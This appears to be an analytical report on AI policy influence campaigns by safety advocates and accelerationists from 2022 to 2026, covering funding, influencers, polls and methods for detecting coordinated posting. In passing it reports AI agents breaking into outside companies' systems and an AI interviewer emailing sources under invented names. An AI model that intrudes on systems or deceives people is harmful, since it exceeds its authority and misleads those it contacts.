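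In December 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given more than $15 million that year to the RAND Corporation, a research institute whose staff had advised the White House on Biden's AI order. This connection is the closest the safety side has come to the kind of influence Sacks had under Trump. But the White House would probably have asked RAND for advice on AI and national security even without that funding.

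Horizon describes itself as non-partisan and says it takes no positions on policy. Outside groups were placing fellows in government long before effective altruism existed. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and Politico found that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that helped pay for the association's AI fellows in the Senate. Congress has few technical experts of its own, so outsiders usually pay for them, and those most willing to pay tend to have an interest in the subject.

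Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, so anyone could look up the arrangement, but a visitor to a Senate office would not necessarily know who was paying the aide they met. The fellows' effect is difficult to determine. They may have improved or slanted particular drafts, but Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety.

Donors with ties to effective altruism also support journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders include Open Philanthropy, pays early-career reporters to work at news organisations such as Time and NBC News. Tarbell says funders have no control over what its reporters write. It also publishes Transformer, which has investigated the accelerationists' political spending. Transformer has criticised the safety side too, pointing out that Public First Action lists transparency among its main AI policy issues but doesn't disclose all its donors.

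### Advertising and paid influencers

Build American AI, the non-profit arm of the super PAC network Leading the Future, planned a much more conventional campaign. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported in October that the group would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. Its organisers said openly that they wanted Congress, not the states, to regulate AI. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, said they would challenge "misinformation" from "ideological groups".

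Build American AI was less open about its work with influencers. *The Influence Machine*, a Substack essay hostile to the AI industry, summarises Taylor Lorenz's investigation of that work for Wired. In April 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 for each TikTok or Instagram video about China and AI. Build American AI supplied the brief and sample scripts, which warned that China was stealing American jobs. One script ended with "I'm Team USA!!!"

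The agency wanted female influencers with left-leaning audiences, so viewers would have heard the message from someone they liked and had no reason to associate with AI investors. The videos were not meant to disclose who had paid for them. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* notes a wider concern that influencers spread political messages without clearly labelling them.

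This is one of the clearest cases of coordination on either side, because the client, the agency, the price and the script are all known. $10 million would buy 2,000 videos at $5,000 each, but there is no public count of how many influencers accepted. The campaign's effect is unknown, but it produced no visible change in opinion, and voters still rejected data centres in November.

The evidence about a news site called The Wire by Acutus is weaker. Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog group critical of OpenAI, found that the site had published 94 articles in about four months without naming an editor or owner. Detection software rated 69% of them as entirely machine-written, although such software makes mistakes. The site's code included a "Generate Story Draft" button and an AI interviewer that emailed people under invented names. One recipient was Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy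 group Encode.

Johnston thought more than a third of the articles read like paid advocacy, and traced the site to consulting firms with links to Leading the Future's network. Those links do not show that Leading the Future ordered or paid for the articles, since political consultants usually have several clients. But whoever ran the site hid from its sources who was writing to them, which is worse than hiding a donor.

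### Humans First

Accelerationists suspect the safety side of disguising itself too. Their main example is Humans First, the conservative group that organised the May 2026 letter to Trump. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, whose early funding came from Open Philanthropy.

Humans First began as an alliance of left and right. The speakers and organisers of a March meeting in a New York church hall included Joe Allen, an associate of Steve Bannon, and Jeremy Ornstein, who became known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later it relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise Trump's rally on 6 January 2021.

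Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, thinks this was a rebranding to win conservative support for regulation. Kremer denies it. She told the Washington Examiner that the left and right work too differently for the alliance to last, that Humans First was already independent when she joined, and that it had taken no money from Moskovitz. She said she became interested in the subject because of stories of chatbots manipulating children.

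Both accounts can be partly true. The origins of Humans First are well documented, and the group should state them plainly, but they don't make its present members insincere. Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley were attacking the AI industry before the group existed, and many religious conservatives have objections of their own. A donor can help these people find one another and write a letter, but would find it much harder to invent their opinions.

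The Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump advocacy group, says effective altruists spent $5.9 billion over six years. That total is almost six times Weiss-Blatt's figure and includes left-leaning political causes and general grant-making. Neither figure measures what the safety side spent on persuading people about AI. The group also says effective altruists hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". Hiring lobbyists from the party in power is normal in Washington, and Leading the Future employs strategists from both parties.

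### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The biggest argument about coordination began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In seven posts he said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. Five days later, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as the posts in which Jan Leike had explained his resignation from OpenAI. X counts views rather than people, so fewer people than that read the thread.

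Anthropic disputed little of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction this decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan under which Anthropic would continue building.

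Sacks and his co-hosts on *All-In* suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected to the election season and to competition from open-source AI, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

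Two later reports gave this suspicion some support. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, writes in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London centre for political technology that had reportedly received effective altruist grants. In 2022 Coxon reportedly won a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation. Goertzel concludes that Coxon was worried about AI before he joined the industry, and that his resignation was part of a planned media strategy.

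The first conclusion seems likely, and it corrects the story of an ordinary programmer who suddenly became afraid. The second needs better evidence, because a student grant in 2022 cannot show who planned a resignation in 2026. Goertzel himself accepts that Coxon's fear seems sincere, and he repeats reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares. Few people would give up shares in Anthropic shortly before it went public just to help with a publicity stunt.

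The online magazine Pirate Wires had more direct evidence. Its post, which the forum user SmokingJoe (2026) copied under the title *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, cited sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with many AI-safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with outside organisations. One source said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, at the time Coxon went public.

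If the sources are right, Coxon misled people about his helpers, and somebody outside Anthropic knew when he would speak. But the sources are anonymous, and the magazine's founder, Mike Solana, has long worked for Peter Thiel's investment firm. Hiring a publicist is also different from staging a resignation. Most people who expect worldwide press attention would want help, and Coxon could have avoided much of the suspicion by disclosing his.

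Coxon was also an odd choice of messenger for the campaign the *All-In* theory describes, in which large AI companies frighten the public into restricting their open-source competitors. He accused two of the largest companies of recklessness while one of them was preparing to sell its shares. His effect is also hard to separate from that of other events. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk called for slower development that month, but they did so after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems.

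### The administration's campaign against effective altruists

In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) describes how the administration answered with its own campaign, casting effective altruists as the enemy. In mid-September the X account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". The officer, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, places these attacks alongside Sacks's charge about the Doomer Industrial Complex, a charge he was still making ten months later.

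Beff Jezos and his friends had begun mocking effective altruism from pseudonymous accounts in 2022. The Defense Department was now doing the same under its own name and with public money. Unlike viewers of the paid lifestyle videos, its readers could see who was speaking.

Trump wrote his own version on his social network, Truth Social. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He blamed Democrats for the panic over AI, which he compared to the investigation of his links with Russia. Basu argues that Trump was adding his own grievances to his Silicon Valley allies' existing claim that the fear of AI was manufactured.

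A political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House then wrote a memo that circulated there. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser claimed that effective altruists had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The mention of shrimp refers to the movement's work on animal welfare. The memo also covers abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", subjects that would alarm many conservatives, but it does not tie Amodei directly to any of them.

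The adviser listed Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement. Daniela's husband once led a philanthropy that funds AI safety. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his warnings. Nobody has said publicly who, if anyone, paid for the memo, which became public only because someone leaked it.

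Anthropic's leaders reject the effective altruist label. Dario Amodei has said he is not an effective altruist, and Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write the principles for Anthropic's Claude models, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". These answers are a fair account of how they see themselves today, but a less complete one of the company's past. Scribner notes that Time found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Still, it is wrong to call the Amodeis founders of effective altruism. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill in 2009.

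The campaign does not seem to have worked on the public, and the officials failed to calm people down. Forlini thinks hostility to AI grew after the campaign began, and suggests that it may have given effective altruism its biggest platform so far. The Politico poll cannot show what caused the change, because Coxon's warning and the hacking incidents were in the news at the same time.

The campaign did not shut Anthropic out either. Five days after the memo became public, Anthropic signed Trump's safety accord. Investors had reason to worry about its relations with the White House, but the company later held the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

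### Size, openness and access to power

Over the past decade the safety side has probably spent more in total, mostly on research, training and salaries, while accelerationists and AI companies have spent more on conventional politics. *The Influence Machine* puts federal lobbying by technology companies with major AI operations at more than $100 million in 2025, though some of that went to other subjects. The safety side's election spending was tiny in the spring, as the essay says, but by late June it had overtaken that of Leading the Future and its allies.

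Neither camp is consistently open about who is behind its messaging. Open Philanthropy published its grants, which made Politico's and Weiss-Blatt's work much easier, and a donor who wanted to run a secret campaign would not have done so. But Public First Action and Build American AI can both hide their donors. The worst documented concealment is on the accelerationist side, where people close to the industry's political network wrote scripts for influencers to present as their own opinions. The claim that Coxon hid his publicist is unconfirmed, but if true, it would be a comparable case.

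The two sides differ most in their access to power. Horizon's fellows were junior staff who could draft a memo or brief a senator, while accelerationists under Trump could phone the president. Curi (2026) reports in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* that when Trump called for the force, officials and executives spent the weekend competing to become his next AI czar. Months earlier, Anthropic's staff had asked whether Amodei could meet Trump, but White House officials advised against it, and one senior official explained that "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

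Access to government changes with elections, though. The safety side had far more of it under Biden, and accelerationists who remember being on the outside then are right.

### Which side organised first

Accelerationists often present e/acc as self-defence against an organised opponent, as Bayeslord did when he cited Bankman-Fried's political influence. The order of events supports part of this claim.

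| Year | Effective altruists and the safety side | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Ord and MacAskill found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate at least 10% of their income | – |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives OpenAI $30 million | – |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy gives $55 million to start a security and technology think tank at Georgetown University | – |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy announces a technology policy fellowship in Washington | – |
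| 2022 | Bankman-Fried's super PAC spends more than $10 million on a congressional primary in May | Jezos announces e/acc in May |
| 2023 | The Future of Life Institute calls for a pause in March | a16z promises money for "techno-optimist" politicians in December |
| 2025 | Public First starts in the autumn | Leading the Future starts in August |

The founders were right that they faced a richer and better organised movement. When Jezos announced e/acc, effective altruists already had billions of dollars in pledges, a think tank and a way of placing people in government. They were also trying to win a seat in Congress for Carrick Flynn, who had researched AI policy. Bankman-Fried's super PAC backed him in an Oregon primary, which he lost the month e/acc appeared.

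But effective altruists were not yet campaigning to stop AI. Flynn's campaign was mainly about preventing pandemics, and the letter calling for a pause came ten months after e/acc began. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had even helped fund OpenAI, which later started the race that accelerationists admire. E/acc's founders were reacting to what they feared effective altruists would do with their influence, and the pause letter made that fear look more reasonable.

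The self-defence claim fits the election money less well. Leading the Future started before Public First, so it was not a reply to that group, though its donors could point to the safety side's work on state laws such as SB 1047. Self-defence also does not explain why accelerationists wanted light regulation in the first place. Technology founders already opposed tight regulation in the February 2017 survey, a month before Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI.

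## Organic persuasion or coordinated campaign

Paid scripts and leaked memos show that people on both sides coordinated some of their messages in 2025 and 2026, but they do not explain why investors had adopted the e/acc label three years earlier or why the White House wanted light regulation. Persuasion, coordination, self-interest and selection (people who already agreed finding or hiring one another) could each explain these choices, and each would leave different evidence.

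| | Persuasion | Coordination | Interest | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Support grows after people meet the argument | Similar messages appear together, often before a vote | Support grows when a rule or a profit comes close | People held the views before they met the movement |
| Who converts | Former opponents, and people with nothing to gain | People with ties to the organisers | People with money at stake | Hardly anyone; sympathisers join |
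| What they say in private | The same reasons they give in public | Instructions, scripts and assignments | Costs, share prices and competitors | Relief that others agree |
| Who pays | Mostly volunteers, with their time | The organisers, sometimes secretly | Companies and investors who stand to gain | Patrons who fund or hire people they already agree with |
| When evidence changes | People revise their views | Everyone changes position together | Views follow the money | People keep their views, and leaders replace them if they want different advice |

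Timing is the easiest of these to check, but it often fits several explanations. Marc Andreessen joined the founders' discussions in March 2023, when the movement was becoming better known and European lawmakers were writing strict AI rules. That timing is consistent with both persuasion and self-interest.

Conversions are more useful evidence of persuasion. Guillaume Verdon says that former doomers write to thank him, but few prominent accelerationists describe having changed their minds about regulation. Andreessen was calling for faster building in 2020, and most technology entrepreneurs in the 2017 survey already opposed tight regulation. This favours selection, in which the movement attracts people who already agree with it. However, persuasion can also make people care more about something they already believe. A survey of opinions could miss the change in an investor who mildly disliked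 regulation in 2021 and gave $25 million to fight it in 2025.

Belief and interest are easiest to tell apart when they conflict, as they did when the government made Anthropic withdraw two models. Andreessen apparently said nothing in public. A committed accelerationist would have had strong reason to protest, but Andreessen also had reason to keep quiet if he valued his access to the president as an investor. His silence fits interest better than conviction, although he may have objected in private or enjoyed seeing Anthropic in trouble.

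The size of AI companies' promised investments may also explain Trump's enthusiasm. Ben Smith (2025), in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, points out that Trump barely mentioned AI during the 2024 campaign. The day after his inauguration, he stood beside Sam Altman to announce a $500 billion investment. An administration official told Smith that the president became more interested when he saw the sums. A large car company might promise $5 billion or $10 billion, and AI companies could promise far more. This is one anonymous official's account, but it could explain why a president would favour the industry without having heard of e/acc.

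### How researchers detect coordination

Organisers can hide who they are and what they want much more easily than they can hide their posts. Researchers therefore usually look for accounts that behave too much alike. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, reviewed 125 papers on the subject. The main signs are:

- **Synchronised posting.** Accounts repeatedly do the same thing within minutes of one another.
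- **Shared wording.** Accounts post nearly identical text, or the same unusual links and hashtags.
- **Account age and names.** Someone created many of the accounts in a short burst, or gave them similar usernames.
- **Automation.** Software estimates how likely it is that a program runs each account. These estimates contain errors, and they miss people who deceive others by hand.

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a clear case of coordination. In one group of 68 accounts, 21 had usernames made up of the word "user" and 12 to 14 digits. Many of these had empty profiles and suspiciously large followings. The researchers also found identical content, artificial voices and accounts that posted within five minutes of one another.

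Most cases need a numerical measure. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, studied accounts that discussed the 2019 British general election. They listed the posts each account had retweeted and gave less weight to popular posts, which many people share independently. They then compared every pair of lists, a and b, using cosine similarity:

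similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If every post has the same weight, two accounts that each retweeted ten posts, eight of them the same, have a similarity score of 0.8. Cinelli and colleagues treated the accounts in the most similar 1% of pairs as coordinated. Those accounts tended to retweet sooner than others and drew in slightly more people. But taking a fixed top percentage will always label some accounts as coordinated, even in a conversation nobody organised.

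Payments are harder to find, because a paid account can post at any hour and in its own words. Evidence of payment comes from contracts, leaked instructions and financial disclosures. Taylor Lorenz learned of the $5,000 influencer videos through reporting, and software that compared their posting times might have missed them.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on the early e/acc accounts, and the result would be hard to interpret. Adherents put the same suffix in their names, copied one another's jokes on purpose and posted at the same time while listening to the same audio room. Software could easily misclassify this as a campaign. The founders' pseudonyms would also make them inauthentic by the standard of Mannocci and colleagues, who apply that label to people who conceal their identity, including Arab Spring protesters who were hiding from the police.

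Investors who agreed on an argument in their group chats would be much less likely to be detected, because their public accounts are years old and belong to real people. Their wording would differ, and only the shared opinion would link their posts. None of the surviving messages shows them doing this for AI policy.

Platforms have trouble with such cases too. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok organised to reserve large numbers of tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and then stayed away, which left many seats empty. Mannocci and colleagues report that Facebook's head of security would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The teenagers used real accounts, and Facebook's definition at the time required fake accounts to be central to the operation.

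Whether anyone was in charge is a separate question from whether the participants were genuine. In January 2021, small investors on Reddit joined together to drive up the share price of GameStop, a video game retailer, and inflicted large losses on hedge funds. They shared a goal and discussed tactics, but no central authority directed them. The e/acc of 2022 and 2023 looks much more like the GameStop campaign than like a network of fake accounts.

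Formal groups leave more evidence than informal ones. Oldenburg and Papyshev used Andreessen's manifesto to represent accelerationism partly because formal organisations are less common among accelerationists. A super PAC like Leading the Future must report its donors and spending, but an informal gathering such as an audio room does not. Part of the apparent growth in coordination after 2024 may therefore reflect increased disclosure.

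### Why an adoption curve cannot settle the question

Even a complete daily count of the people who added "e/acc" to their profiles would not show whether someone had started the trend deliberately. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), explains why. It covers decisions in which people watch what others do before they act, such as whether to join a riot or a strike. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person will.

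Let r(t) be the share of the group that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

The process stops when nobody new joins. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, then the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

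If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the same instigator breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter observed that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens.

An organiser could restart the failed riot by planting one extra person who will riot no matter what anyone else does. The instigator and the plant make two rioters, which is enough for both people with a threshold of 2 to join. Those four bring in the people with thresholds of 3 and 4, and the crowd keeps growing this way until all 100 people and the plant have joined.

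This second riot grows faster than the original one, but a genuine enthusiast with a threshold of 0 would have produced exactly the same curve as the plant. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know why that person joined, which a count of participants doesn't show.

Andreessen's use of the e/acc label may have made other investors feel safer using it. He had much more influence than an ordinary user because people pay more attention to a billionaire who might fund them. His earlier writing suggests that he was a genuine enthusiast, but the adoption curve would have looked the same if someone had recruited him.

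The model also gives a reason not to judge people's beliefs by how many of them added the suffix. A founder who added it after 60 friends had done so might have cared very little about it, and might have removed it if those friends had removed theirs.

Real cascades may be less fragile than this example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a little randomness to people's behaviour and found that outcomes became less sensitive to tiny differences between groups. Someone who normally waits for two others might occasionally join after seeing one, which would fill the gap without an organiser. A movement's success is therefore poor evidence that somebody planted its early supporters.

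### Cultural capture

Selection can explain how David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan brought their opinions into government, but not why officials from outside their circle listened to them. The law professor James Kwak's idea of cultural capture may help. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why American regulators so often sided with banks before the crash of 2008. He thought that bribes and the hope of a well-paid job were an incomplete answer, and described three other influences:

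- **Identity:** regulators trust people whom they see as members of their own group.
- **Status:** they defer to people who seem richer, cleverer or more successful, even on subjects where that success is irrelevant.
- **Relationships:** they find it harder to act against people they meet often and whose good opinion they want.

Kwak supports each of these with laboratory experiments. In one, researchers told some participants that their trivia quiz scores had made them "stars", but had assigned the title more or less at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Experiments with small sums are very different from government policymaking, but lobbyists would be unlikely to spend so much time on dinners and introductions if personal contact made no difference.

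One of Kwak's cases resembles the dispute over state AI laws. In 2003 the main federal regulator of national banks proposed overriding more state laws and received over 2,700 comments. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the proposal. The regulator changed some details but kept the central proposal. Kwak accepts that the regulator had a respectable argument, since one national rule can be cheaper to follow than fifty. Supporters of a national AI law make the same argument, and it may be right regardless of who supports it.

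Trump's White House had all three influences. Other founders regarded Sacks, a founder and investor, as one of their own, whereas Dario Amodei of Anthropic struck one senior official as too odd to meet Trump. The people who asked for light regulation were among the richest in the world, and many of them had known one another for years through start-ups, chats and podcasts. Kwak expects these influences to matter most when a subject is complicated and officials have little time or expertise. AI policy fits that description well, because even researchers disagree about how dangerous the next model will be.

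Kwak admits that cultural capture is usually impossible to prove, since officials nearly always have a plausible public reason for their decisions. The clearest evidence comes from private communications, such as the emails from the Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation of Goldman Sachs after the crash, which Kwak (2016) discusses in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*. One official argued for leniency partly on the ground that most defendants were "good people who have done one bad thing". A colleague had warned against thinking like the bankers they were investigating. No similar exchange about AI has come out of Trump's White House, so cultural capture there is only a plausible guess.

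The 2026 reversals also showed the limits of the investors' influence. Their circle could weaken the planned reviews of AI models but not stop them, because security officials had their own colleagues and sources of status, and a professional duty to expect attacks.

Kwak's idea of cultural capture applies equally to the safety side, and anyone who suspects it only when the other side is in power is probably using it as an insult. Under Biden, officials worked with fellows and researchers whom Open Philanthropy had helped to fund, and those people often shared friends and a way of thinking about risk. An accelerationist could fairly say that this group had its own idea of who was serious.

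### What the public thinks

Persuasion on a large scale should show up in opinion polls. The results below come from several pollsters, who asked quite different questions.

- **2025:** When Gallup asked about rules for AI, 16% of Americans said each company should be able to write its own. Some 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release.
- **December 2025:** Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll that offered a choice between careful development to manage risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten voters chose care and two in ten chose speed.
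- **September 2026:** In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults described by Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% agreed with that title, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it was too slow.
- **September 2026:** Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Some 86% were in favour and 9% were against.
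- **October 2026:** In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less.
- **October 2026:** Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, surveyed 2,980 people for the University of Southern California. Some 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day.

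The Fox News question is especially useful because it included the accelerationists' best political argument, competition with China, and most voters still chose caution. A later Fox News article, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, reported that only 6% of voters thought the use of AI was moving too slowly. Between 6% and 8% is a small minority, but 8% of American adults is more than 20 million people, far more than have ever called themselves e/acc.

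Some of the questions make regulation sound better than it might be in practice. Few people will oppose "independent safety standards" when nobody tells them what the standards require or who would enforce them. According to MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. But when Navigator Research asked people which three bodies they most trusted to do it, only 33% chose a new federal agency, while 48% chose independent experts. Accelerationists can also point out that 63% of voters in the later Fox News poll doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

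Advocacy groups tend to claim more than the evidence supports. Public Citizen (2026), which campaigns against corporate power, says voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development". Polls by less committed organisations found milder views. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to promoting innovation and to keeping AI under human control. Half of Navigator Research's respondents named health and science among the things that made them most hopeful about AI.

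The investors pushed hardest on state laws, where the public seems least convinced. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) made voters choose between policies and found that overriding state AI laws did worst. The institute campaigns for AI safety and chose the alternatives, so its ranking calls for some caution, but the result is consistent with the Senate's 99 to 1 vote.

Polling over time gives some evidence about the two sides' campaigns. In April 2025, about 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The share was 55% by March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and 53% at the end of September. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic earlier that month, and Trump had called fears of AI catastrophe a hoax. Neither seems to have had much effect on the share, unless their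 effects cancelled out.

Attention to AI grew far more than support for regulating it. Navigator Research found that the share of people who put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on tripled from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. Support for regulation rose by six points over the same period. The warnings and the attacks on doomers may have made people care more about a subject on which most already had a position.

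Spending money to promote the argument has not visibly helped either. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reported that Alex Bores was far from leading his race when Leading the Future made him its first target, and that the attack helped his campaign. He lost seven months later, but to another supporter of AI regulation.

### The data-centre votes

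Ballot measures have an advantage over polls because voters know the result will count. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres in November 2026, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

This was a heavy defeat for companies that want to build quickly, but national opposition is weaker than it suggests. Residents usually organise a ballot measure where many people are already angry. In a survey from February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. If the neutral people stayed at home, opponents would win by 70% to 30%. With margins like that across the country, the industry would lose nearly every vote, even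 though half of Americans did not object.

The measures also concerned data centres rather than AI models. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and someone could vote against a data centre for those reasons while also opposing licensing requirements for AI companies. Still, an accelerationist who measures progress by energy use needs many data centres, and voters were refusing to have them nearby.

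The polls and votes make it very unlikely that acceleration reached government by winning over the public. It could still have persuaded officials and investors, who are a tiny part of any sample. But a movement that persuades only powerful people depends on access to them, and therefore on the relationships Kwak describes.

### A European comparison

Europe is a partial test of how far an accelerationist slogan can spread without American campaign money. In 2024 European founders and programmers, including Pieter Levels and Andreas Klinger, began using "EU/acc" for the idea that Europe should make it much easier to start and expand technology companies. They took the suffix and the optimism from effective accelerationism, but not its arguments about thermodynamics.

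In October 2024, Klinger and others turned part of this into a specific demand by launching EU-INC, a petition for a single form of company valid across the European Union. A start-up that expands from Germany to France and Spain has to deal with several systems of company law, and investors often dislike unfamiliar ones. More than 10,000 people signed, including many well-known founders and investors.

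The campaign did well. In January 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the Commission would propose such a company and call it "EU Inc." In March the Commission published its proposal, which would let founders register a company online within 48 hours. As the petitioners had asked, it chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member country. The European Parliament and national governments still had to agree to the proposal.

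The petitioners clearly influenced the name, and probably some of the details, but the policy was older than the petition. Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, recommended a common European business code in April 2024. Von der Leyen promised a new EU-wide legal status for innovative companies that July, and Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness supported a similar idea in September. Without needing a super PAC, the campaigners gave a memorable name and evidence of demand to officials who already agreed with them, so this was selection with some help from persuasion.

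The comparison has two weaknesses. The campaign had little election money, but some of the signatories were rich and well connected, which gave it plenty of access. It also asked for something much less controversial than freedom from AI safety rules. Trade unions worried that companies would use the new form to avoid national worker protections, whereas critics of loosening AI safety rules fear that AI could help someone build a biological weapon.

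The effort to weaken the EU's AI Act would be a closer match for the American campaign. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay some of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. But large technology companies had lobbied hard for changes, and the American government had criticised European regulation for months, so this case cannot show what a slogan achieves without money. The EU Inc. case shows only that an accelerationist slogan can help shape a policy quickly when officials already want it and few people object.

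### The explanations by stage

The best explanation changes as the movement gets closer to power. In the table, "strong" means an explanation fits most of the documented spread at that stage, "moderate" means it fits part of it, and "weak" means there is little evidence for it. These ratings are judgements, and deleted messages or undisclosed payments could change them if they came to light, especially the ratings for coordination before 2025. Several explanations can be strong at the same stage, since a sincere believer can also have money at stake and pay for a campaign.

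| Stage | Persuasion | Coordination | Interest | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023: the label spreads among founders and investors | Moderate: the message gave people confidence and a shared name, but few clear conversions are on record | Weak: the founders designed the message, but nobody has shown that they paid people or assigned tasks | Moderate: investors stood to gain, but they had opposed regulation for years without the label | Strong: Andreessen and most technology entrepreneurs already held similar views |
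| 2024: investors endorse Trump and fight SB 1047 | Weak: most of those involved had already taken a side | Moderate: companies and investors lobbied openly, and some repeated the same mistaken claims about the bill | Strong: tax and crypto mattered at least as much as AI | Moderate: Trump had promised to repeal Biden's AI order before the investors endorsed him |
| 2025: members of the circle take office and write policy | Moderate: Sacks eventually won Trump over on state laws, but the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium | Moderate: Leading the Future started in August, after the main appointments and the action plan | Strong: AI companies promised huge investments and wanted fewer rules | Strong: the White House hired people who already favoured light regulation |
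| 2026: security fears and elections test the policy | Weak: voters still wanted more regulation, and Mythos alarmed officials | Strong: donors paid for advertisements and influencer scripts, and Trump's allies circulated a memo against effective altruists | Strong: investors and AI companies defended their access and lobbied for shorter reviews | Moderate: the science council came mostly from industry, but the new task force drew largely on officials from outside the circle |
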